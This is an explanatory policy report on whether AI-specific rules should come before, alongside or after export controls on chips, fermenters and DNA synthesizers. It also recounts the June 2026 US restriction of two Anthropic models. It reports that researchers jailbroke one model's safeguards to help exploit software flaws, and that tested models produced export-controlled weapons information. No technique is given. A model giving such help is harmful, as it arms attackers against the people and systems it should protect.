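# Sequencing AI-specific rules against broader dual-use technology controls

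## Dual-use controls, AI-specific rules and the possible orders of adoption

Dual-use technology has both legitimate civilian uses and military or seriously harmful ones. It includes goods, software and knowledge, from machine tools and lasers to pathogens, computer chips and the drawings for making them. Governments have restricted exports of dual-use technology for decades, mostly by requiring sellers to apply for a licence. In recent years they have also begun to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI), which is dual-use because a model that can explain virology to a student can also explain it to someone who intends harm.

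AI-specific rules and broader dual-use controls overlap. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might want an AI model's advice, a machine that builds DNA and a tank to grow the result in, and a government could control any of these. The sequencing question is whether new AI rules should come before, alongside or after new controls on the equipment.

### How a licence system works

A fermenter is a closed vessel in which microorganisms or cells grow under controlled conditions. Brewers and vaccine makers use fermenters, and a weapons programme could use the same model to grow a pathogen. This makes fermenters dual-use under *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the European Union's basic export law, which covers items with both civil and military uses, including anything that can be used in making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

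Many ordinary objects would meet that definition, so governments narrow it with a control list, which uses technical parameters to describe the items that need an export licence. The fermenter entry in the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), a list agreed among exporting states, covers vessels of 20 litres or more that can grow microorganisms, or live cells for producing viruses or toxins, without spreading aerosols. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which set the EU list until November 2026, had the same threshold. The entry applies regardless of the buyer, so it covers a 30-litre vessel of this kind sold to a yoghurt factory but not a 15-litre one sold to a weapons laboratory.

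Suppose a Danish manufacturer sells a 30-litre fermenter to a vaccine company in Brazil. The fermenter is on the list, so the manufacturer needs a licence. Member states grant licences themselves, so it applies to the Danish authority. It has to supply full information about the buyer, the destination and the use, normally with an end-use statement declaring what the item is for. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end-user and usually lasts up to two years.

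Routine trade can use lighter forms of authorisation. A global authorisation can cover several buyers or countries, usually if the exporter runs an internal compliance programme. A general authorisation is a standing permission open to any exporter who meets its terms. The main one allows eligible shipments to the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and a few other countries without an individual licence (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026).

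For the Brazilian sale, Danish officials would weigh Denmark's international commitments, any sanctions, foreign and security policy, the stated end use and the risk that the buyer would pass the tank on to somebody else. Under the European Union regulation, they must also check whether another member state has already refused an essentially identical transaction. If one has, they consult it, and it has ten working days to respond. Denmark may still grant the licence, but must then explain the decision to the other members. It can also suspend or revoke a licence later.

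A 15-litre tank would be too small for the list and would ordinarily ship without a licence application. It could still fall under the catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items based on who will use them or for what. In the EU version, exporters need a licence once the authority has told them that the item is or may be for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or their missiles. The same applies to military use in a country under an arms embargo, and to parts for military goods that were exported illegally. Exporters who already know of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

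The catch-all control covers fermenters below 20 litres only when somebody knows or suspects that they are intended for weapons use. Australia Group experts are evidently worried about the remaining gap, and they propose that governments warn industry about these smaller fermenters, especially aggregate orders and designs for use in combined systems.

The controls also cover knowledge. If the Danish firm emails production drawings for its 30-litre model to Brazil, or describes them over the telephone, that is an export. The drawings can need their own licence, although approval of the tank also covers the minimum information for installing, running and repairing it. If the same drawings are already in a published textbook, the firm can send them freely, because the European Commission list exempts technology in the public domain. It also exempts basic scientific research and the minimum information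 needed for a patent application. "Public domain" here means available without restrictions on further dissemination, and copyright does not count as such a restriction.

The American system has much the same parts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Department of Commerce power over dual-use exports (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The department keeps a Commerce Control List, and unlisted items of US origin remain subject to controls on end users and end uses. The statutory definition of dual-use is a little wider than the European one, since it mentions terrorism and law-enforcement uses alongside military ones. The export regulations also generally exempt unclassified technology or software that its owner has released without restrictions on further dissemination (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*). This exemption matters a good deal for AI models, because some developers publish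 theirs for anyone to copy, but hardly at all for physical equipment such as fermenters.

### The four regimes and the national laws behind them

Most entries on these lists come from four groups of supplier states, known as the multilateral export control regimes. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, outlines them as follows:

- Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975): nuclear-related equipment, materials and technology.
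- Australia Group (1985): exports that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.
- Missile Technology Control Regime (1987): missiles and other uncrewed aircraft able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, with related dual-use items.
- Wassenaar Arrangement (1996): conventional arms and related dual-use items, a broad category that includes much of electronics and computing.

*The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, describes the regimes as informal groups whose members agree on guidelines. The regimes issue no licences. The Wassenaar Arrangement states that members apply its measures under their own laws and at their own discretion. So the 20-litre threshold binds the Danish manufacturer only because EU law repeats it and Danish officials apply it. In the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), a code letter beneath an entry shows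 which regime it came from, such as A for the Australia Group or W for Wassenaar.

Members of an export control regime can agree on a change well before any exporter has to obey it, and the delay differs from country to country. Changes require consensus, so a single government can hold one up.

### What counts as an AI-specific rule

An AI-specific rule is a legal duty or limit that applies to an AI model, its training, its release or its developer. Examples include a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and a duty to report very large training runs. A broader dual-use control is a restriction on other dual-use technologies, or a general export control that can also cover AI.

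This report classifies each rule by what its duty attaches to, regardless of the statute it appears in or the government's aim. A licence requirement for advanced chips is therefore a broader dual-use control, even if its whole purpose is to slow a rival's AI programme. If the requirement is written for AI models, it counts as an AI-specific rule even when it appears in an export control list. The distinction is slightly artificial, but without it we could not say consistently which type of rule came first.

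AI rules also use some terms that fermenter rules do not. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model, counted in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second completes 10^22 in 10^7 seconds, about 116 days. A thousand such machines complete 10^25 in the same time. Chip controls can apply to the speed of the hardware, and training rules to the total number of operations. The EU list in force since 20 November 2026 covers chips with a "Total Processing Performance" of at least 6,000, and some data-centre chips from 1,600. According to the National Law Review, Total Processing Performance is a measure of peak computing power. A training threshold would count total operations, whichever chips performed them and however long they took. A developer could therefore cross the training threshold by running chips that fall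 below the hardware threshold for long enough.

*Model weights* are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. SIPRI describes the trained weights as essentially the "knowledge" of the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Weights can leave the country as a file transfer, which the authorities are much less likely to see than a fermenter passing through a port, where customs officers can stop it.

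A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest capability existing at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is unremarkable today. A rule for "frontier models" therefore applies to different models as the technology advances, even if nobody amends the text. A fixed threshold in a dual-use control, such as twenty litres, changes only when the members of the regime agree to change it.

### Three orders, and four meanings of "first"

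Dual-use controls as a whole came long before AI-specific rules. The oldest regime dates from 1975, and nobody proposes to repeal the lists and start again with AI. The open question is the order of the next additions, and there are three possibilities.

*AI first* means that a government regulates models or their developers while leaving its other controls roughly as they are, and returns to chips, synthesizers and other dual-use technologies later. *Together* means adopting both kinds of rules in one package, or in separate measures that start at the same time. *AI later* means tightening controls on equipment, materials or hardware before regulating models. A country could choose different orders for different risks, such as regulating models first for cyber risks, where there is little equipment to control, and equipment first for biology.

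American export policy up to 2025 looks most like the last of these. Cremean finds that the government focused on the hardware that powers AI and was slow to add AI itself to the control list, even after flagging it as a high-risk emerging technology. The few software controls applied only to niche models with closed weights. It isn't clear that anyone planned this as a sequence. Cremean says agencies held back because many software controls would have been ineffective.

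Even with the order settled, "first" remains ambiguous, because a rule can be dated from its international agreement, its adoption, its publication or the day it takes effect. These dates can be far apart, as a recent change to the controls on DNA synthesizers shows. By 1 October 2025 the Australia Group list covered automated machines designed to build continuous chains of more than 500 bases, the chemical letters of DNA. The EU list published six weeks later still had a threshold of 1,500 bases and covered only machines with an error rate below 5%. The Commission adopted the lower threshold on 14 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The new list was published on 19 November and took effect the next day, more than thirteen months after the date on the Australia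 Group's list.

So there are at least four dates to keep apart:

- *Negotiation*: when governments or legislators start bargaining over the rule.
- *Adoption*: when the competent body formally approves it.
- *Entry into force*: when it becomes binding.
- *Enforcement*: when officials actually check compliance and penalise breaches.

The order of two rules can change from one stage to the next. Suppose a European legislature had adopted a testing duty for AI models in June 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The AI rule would have been adopted three months before the synthesizer threshold but taken effect about six weeks after it. If the AI regulator then spent a year hiring people able to judge the tests, while export officials handled the new entry as part of their existing work, enforcement of the AI rule would lag even further behind. Some rules are never enforced. The US Commerce Department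 adopted the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 and then declined to enforce it.

Which date matters depends on the purpose. For stopping a shipment, the dates of entry into force and enforcement matter. Firms start to adjust earlier. Mondaq, for example, advised exporters to review their product classifications between the adoption of the new EU list and its entry into force. For bargaining between states, the start of negotiations may matter most, since that is when governments give the issue their attention and make concessions.

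### Where order could make a difference

The order of adoption could matter in several ways. The first rule may fix definitions and thresholds that later ones inherit. AI capabilities and laboratory equipment spread at different speeds, so a year's delay may do more harm with one than with the other. A harmful project requires several steps, and a control on one step can change how useful a control on the next is. Order could also affect what inspectors can verify, for instance if they need records of chips before they can check claims about training. It may determine whether companies have to build one compliance system or two. States may accept limits on one technology only as part of a bargain over another, but linking the two could also cause both to fail.

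Few works directly address the order of adoption. Writers on export controls tend to take the existing system as given and ask how AI fits into it. SIPRI, for example, examines which algorithms, training data and models the current lists already cover, and Cremean tests AI controls against the criteria of the 2018 Act. Most of the evidence on order therefore comes from related debates. Biosecurity researchers disagree about whether to screen DNA orders or regulate models first, and there is a similar debate about whether to control chipmaking equipment, chips or model weights first. The histories of the biological and chemical weapons treaties, which states negotiated separately, are closer to a record of results, though the technologies involved behave rather differently from software. Work on compliance and verification explains some of the practical mechanics. A comparison of two similar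 countries that adopted the same rules in opposite orders would settle the matter, but no such pair seems to exist.

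## How proposals define what they cover and when they take effect

A proposal to regulate AI before, alongside or after other technologies has to specify what the rule covers and what brings it into effect. These choices partly determine which rules come first. A rule that depends on test results, for instance, cannot take effect until someone can run the tests.

### Lists and the general-purpose criterion

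Control lists describe items by parameters, such as the volume of a fermenter. The first article of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, instead bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. This is known as a general-purpose criterion, because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of germs and applies to any technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines such a criterion with lists of chemicals.

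In principle, the criterion still applies as technology changes. If somebody designs a virus for a weapon next year, using tools that nobody has invented yet, the convention already bans it. But the criterion is hard to apply, because an inspector can measure a tank in a minute but has to investigate to find out what its owner intends. The catch-all control in export law has the same weakness.

A list is easier to apply but goes out of date, sometimes because people work around it. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of European rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to get commercially useful traits without falling under the rules. The resulting crops may be no safer than those made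 with recombinant DNA.

Training compute is the obvious parameter for defining which AI systems a rule covers, but a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. A later MIRI post, from December 2025, suggests that "catch-up" progress, made by developers matching what others have already achieved, might be as fast as 60-fold a year, in which case the same four-year fall would take about thirteen months.

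Compute thresholds can also cover the wrong systems from the start. Wang and colleagues point out that a threshold may miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing power and include a harmless climate model that needs a lot.

A purpose-based rule avoids these problems, but a general-purpose model has no particular purpose. The same model can write children's stories and debug code, and its developer cannot foresee most of its uses. Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to target applications and their consequences. They would allow technical thresholds only if rules on uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

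### Four triggers

**A fixed date** requires a clear definition of who must do what and an office ready to receive the paperwork, but no measurement of the technology. MIRI's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would give each country 120 days from entry into force to find its large clusters of AI chips and submit a register of them. To do this, officials would need sales records, a reporting duty for owners and the power to inspect buildings. The date can also be immediate. China began requiring registration of certain technology exports on 16 October 2026, the day it announced the requirement (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The weakness of a fixed date is that it applies regardless of what the technology can do by then.

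**A compute threshold** requires a counting method, a duty to report training runs in advance and some way of checking the reports. Its main advantage is that it can apply before training begins. MIRI notes that developers can estimate a run's total compute in advance, so officials can stop the run before a dangerous model exists. It is unclear how to treat computing power used to run a model, which can also improve its performance, or computing power used for post-training, the further training of a model after its main training run.

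**A tested capability** is closer to what governments worry about, but it requires much more preparation. Somebody has to design the tests, set the pass mark and get access to the model. Wang and colleagues explain that general-purpose models are harder to test than older AI systems. Evaluators can check a credit-scoring system against loans whose outcomes they already know. They have no complete set of known answers for everything a general-purpose model might do, and its results can change with the prompt or a little extra training.

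In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers publish model weights only after a risk assessment, with the degree of openness depending on the result. But they found no commonly adopted standard for such decisions, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

MIRI objects that a capability test comes too late, because nobody knows what a model can do until after training. The delay matters most if the model itself might escape control. If the worry is misuse, a test between training and release may be early enough, provided nobody steals the weights in the meantime.

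Using **an incident** as the trigger requires a definition of what counts, a duty to report it and a way to establish the cause. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend mandatory reporting of adverse events. They note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it includes only what journalists chose to cover. They also note that investigators can usually trace a harm in transport to a faulty product, while researchers still dispute the cause of harms linked to social media. AI will probably produce cases of both kinds.

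An incident trigger therefore cannot work until an earlier AI-specific rule requires incidents to be reported. Countries have only begun to arrange such reporting between themselves. The United States and China were making progress in October 2026 on a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. An incident trigger also cannot protect against a harm from which nobody recovers.

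Governments can also restrict specific models without setting a general trigger. KSL reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the restrictions were later lifted. This approach is quick, but other developers cannot tell from it whether their models will be restricted next.

A proposal can combine triggers. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors monitor only training runs above a compute threshold, so they don't have to test every small model. The inspectors can then pause a run if they see worrying capabilities.

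### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has 1.5 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and is very good at finding flaws in software. Three countries have different rules:

- Country A regulates models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The model is over the threshold by a factor of three, and the developer knows this before training starts.
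- Country B regulates models with at least 2 trillion parameters. The model is 25% below the threshold, so the rule never applies.
- Country C regulates models that pass a test of finding software flaws. The rule applies, but only once somebody has run the test.

A single law would cover the model if meeting any one of the three conditions were enough, but not if it required all three. China's draft export catalogue treats the same compute and parameter figures as alternatives, along with a test of world-leading capability, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

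If the compute needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds each year, a rival could match the model with 10^26 operations after one year, exactly at Country A's threshold, and with 3.3 × 10^25 after two, well below it. Country C's test would still cover the new model if its testers had kept up.

If the developer is in Country B, it can lawfully publish the weights, and people in Countries A and C can then download a model their own governments would have restricted. So an early rule in one country may achieve little if another country has set its threshold slightly too high.

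### Limiting compute first

The MIRI draft is the most detailed proposal for putting AI limits first. A forerunner, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably share human aims, or how much compute it would take to build one. They say many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, a risk Scher and colleagues consider far too high. They would therefore set the limit well below the level of existing frontier models.

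Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or about four times the limit. The model in the worked example would be 300 times over the limit. If it already existed when the agreement took effect, people could keep using it but could train it further with no more than 10^23 operations.

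Inspectors would check compliance by tracking the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two years of continuous use to perform 10^24 operations.

The draft combines both ways of defining scope. Its first article bans the development of superintelligence "by any means", which is a general-purpose criterion. Another clause presumes that anyone who exceeds the numerical limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would have to prove only that the limits were exceeded, not what the developer intended.

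In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could also change a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. The EU took far longer to change its threshold for DNA synthesizers.

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for clearer evidence of danger because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which is more intrusive. Chips would also keep spreading while governments waited, and states might build secret data centres. They also don't think society can rely on building defences, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a while.

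The draft treaty prioritises AI, but it would introduce AI-specific and broader dual-use controls together. The training limit is specific to AI, while the chip register and the export controls on chips are dual-use controls. Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the treaty, which they call hypothetical. Governments would start by tracking chips, then exchange information about data centres, and only then negotiate the ban on large training runs.

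The most serious objection is that the limit would not hold for long. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. MIRI's own figures support them. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after the first year, about two after the second and less than one after the third.

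Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why the draft also restricts AI research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a few people improving an algorithm leave much less physical evidence than a data centre. MIRI concedes that verification would become even harder if AI systems able to do the research themselves became widespread. In their July 2026 version, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett still describe the proposal as technically sufficient if governments implemented it "today", but warn that further advances could weaken it.

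### Defending downstream of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, because a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

In phishing, for example, an attacker sends deceptive emails to steal passwords, and might use AI to read social media profiles, choose targets and write a personal message to each. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, so a restriction on the model will either block honest users or let the attacker through. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the defences belong where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training.

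They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where they would screen purchases and restrict dangerous materials. Screening DNA orders, the subject of a June 2026 letter, is one such measure. It works whether the customer got the idea from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

They call their general strategy resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. For them, this includes export controls on hardware, licences for building models and bans on publishing weights. Their dispute with MIRI is thus mostly about where in the chain to intervene, and much less about whether the law mentions AI.

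*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the essay argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. It warns that if governments rely on restricting models, one cheaper training method could undo the whole defence. The essay accepts that short delays, such as those for testing before release, could give defenders time to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this interval an adaptation buffer, and she and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks disagree about how governments should respond to it.

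The best reply probably draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of how technology spreads. They argue that organisations adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. But as they acknowledge in the later essay, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The defenders include schools, hospitals and power grids, which they describe as under-defended, and these would depend on help from a federal government they describe as not very competent at this sort of work. A new capability could plausibly reach attackers in weeks and hospital IT departments in years, and a limit on the model would at least delay the attackers.

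The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) adds that the pace depends on the most aggressive adopters, above all AI companies. If they use AI to speed up AI research, capabilities could jump well before ordinary institutions have adapted. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose views prompted the later essay, stresses that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, which makes it hard to prepare a defence.

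Kapoor and Narayanan respond by citing the history of cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than humans at finding certain software flaws, and these tools came to be used mainly for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers were well ahead for a time in the early internet. The precedent seems fairly strong for software, where a single patch can protect millions of machines, but less reassuring for biology, where nothing works quite like a patch.

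These differences come from a disagreement about how to act on a risk that nobody can measure. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that figures such as a 10% chance of extinction have no proper basis, because there are no similar past events and no good model to derive them from. They don't think governments should restrict people's freedom based on such estimates, and prefer measures that would help whichever side is right.

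Still, the two camps agree on some early steps. Scher and colleagues want AI companies to share information with governments now, and want governments to prepare for incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These are mostly AI-specific rules, but they collect information and do not limit what anyone can build. They would also supply some of the information that the later triggers depend on.

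The table compares the main proposals, including China's draft. The source for the draft's ranking test is The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

| Proposal | Object controlled | Trigger | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | AI training | Compute threshold | AI first |
| Scher and colleagues | AI training, chip clusters and AI research | Compute threshold; fixed date for the chip register | AI first, with chip controls alongside |
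| Özcan and colleagues | Publication of model weights | Risk assessment before release | AI rules together with wider preparedness |
| Wang and colleagues | Uses of AI and their consequences | Type of use; technical thresholds as a last resort | Rules on uses first, model thresholds later |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Computer systems, dangerous materials and biological orders | None; defences start now | Downstream defences first, limits on models later if at all |
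| China's draft catalogue (The Straits Times) | AI, biomedical and solar technology | Fixed date for registration; then compute, size or a top-ten ranking for large models | Together |

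## Applying existing export controls to AI models

A government with export controls can apply them to AI models without passing a new law if models fit the existing categories. Officials have to decide whether a model is software or technology, how closely it relates to a listed item, and whether an exemption applies. In June 2026 the United States used its export controls to cut foreign users off from two commercial models. It had no binding federal rule written for AI that could have done the same.

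### The classification tests

A company might want to send two models abroad as files. One is a general chatbot. The other is a small model that an arms manufacturer trained on its own test data to help design a missile seeker, the sensor that guides a missile to its target. In this example, the seeker is on the military control list, which works much like the dual-use list.

The exporter first has to decide whether a model is software or technology, and SIPRI thinks it could be either. Technology here means specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a product. The Wassenaar definition gives blueprints, formulae and "models" as examples, but the word "models" does little to settle whether AI models count as technology, because it was in use long before anyone exported one. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*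 (2026), traces the word in the American regulations to at least 1996.

Software needs a licence if the control list describes it directly, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology needs one only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning that the item depends on it to reach or exceed the controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

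The seeker model meets both tests fairly easily. Its developer built it for one listed component, and it is also "required" if its designs bring the seeker up to the listed performance. The chatbot meets neither test, even if an engineer consults it while working on a seeker, because its developer did not design it for that and the seeker's performance does not depend on it.

For harder cases, SIPRI suggests looking at how the developer made the model. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required", even if the finished model does. Raw data is also weak evidence, but the way a developer selects, labels and structures it shows what the model is for. Many arms manufacturers prepare their own data, which makes their models easier to classify. A general model with some extra training on seeker data would be harder to classify. The words "or modified" may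 cover it, but governments differ in how strictly they apply them, so one country could require a licence when another does not.

The public-domain exemption generally covers a chatbot if its developer has already published the weights. As a result, a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers may face controls, while one that posts similar weights for anyone to download usually will not, even though nobody can reverse that release.

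The catch-all control comes last and can apply if the chatbot's buyer is a missile laboratory in a country under an arms embargo. This works reasonably well when a company sells a model file to one buyer, but a company that offers a chatbot to millions of people through a website rarely knows what any of them is building.

The existing tests therefore cover narrow models well but hardly apply to general ones, which worry governments most. SIPRI favors clearer guidance on "required" and "specially designed", new list entries for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, and military end-use controls that cover more high-risk buyers and destinations. It doesn't recommend extending the tests to every widely used model, because that would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

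### Controlled answers from an uncontrolled model

Some of a chatbot's answers might need an export licence even if the chatbot itself does not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* sets out the argument under American law, which has one set of regulations for dual-use items and another, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, for military ones. Both define controlled information by its content, so a detailed drawing of a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or a model produced it.

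The Law Reform Institute tested whether models from four leading American developers would produce export-controlled information. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. They worked with an expert who had classified military items for the State Department, and found that every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. The result is a proof of concept, because nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were correct, and an incorrect design is of little use to a weapons programme.

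If such an answer goes to a user in China, somebody has exported it. The user is the recipient, so the most defensible candidate for the exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access. Because civil liability for export violations is strict, the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

The public-domain exemption covers only some of a model's answers. Models are trained largely on public text, and many of their answers repeat it. But a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and an answer to one user is not a publication, even when anyone can use the model.

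Compliance is the main difficulty. Deciding whether a single document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location. The same information might go freely to a Canadian in Canada, need a licence for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about both. Developers cannot classify every answer as the model produces it, and blocking whole subjects would ruin the product for students and engineers.

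The problem is easier to manage inside a laboratory. Companies can log how employees use unreleased models and screen staff with access, as universities and defence firms already do with other controlled technology. For public models, the article recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive fields, accept imperfect compliance, and consider what foreign models can already provide.

An existing rule can apply to a new technology in principle for years before anyone works out how to comply with it. Adding a chatbot to a control list would not solve this problem, because an approved model could still give an answer containing controlled information.

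### The events of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, with the help of classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order stated that nothing in its section on the framework authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models.

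A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes Fable as a version of Mythos with extra safeguards to make it suitable for public use. Mythos is exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had at first limited its release to selected partners.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either of two AI models. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The requirement also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Because the company could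 not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, had reportedly told officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to help find and exploit software flaws. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the former White House AI adviser David Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had found a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives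 signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. He had determined that the safeguards for these users were adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The version with extra safeguards remained unavailable for a few more days, even though it was less dangerous.

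On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three commitments that Anthropic made in return:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to report malicious activity to the government.

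Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order. Legion is an American company with developers in Canada, and it had built its product on Fable. The complaint argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no existing export classification covered access to a model hosted in the cloud. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers at Spencer Fane report in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, and no court ruled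 on the legal question.

### Two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sent such letters before, including to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter rested on two provisions.

The first was section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (section 4817 in the US Code), which lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties questioned whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that they said the act requires before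 officials identify an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters don't need one (S&P Global, 2026). That explains how BIS sends the letters, but it doesn't quite answer the members' question about section 1758.

The second ground was section 744.22 of the export regulations, a catch-all control that requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for using it, given what the models could reportedly do. But the provision concerns named countries, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, so even a Canadian in Ottawa needed a licence. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying the provision this broadly.

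Both grounds also assume that the models are items under the export regulations. The nearest precedent was the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights. A model counts as technology only if it is information necessary for developing, producing or using some other controlled item, and Lutnick didn't identify such an item.

### Whether remote access is an export

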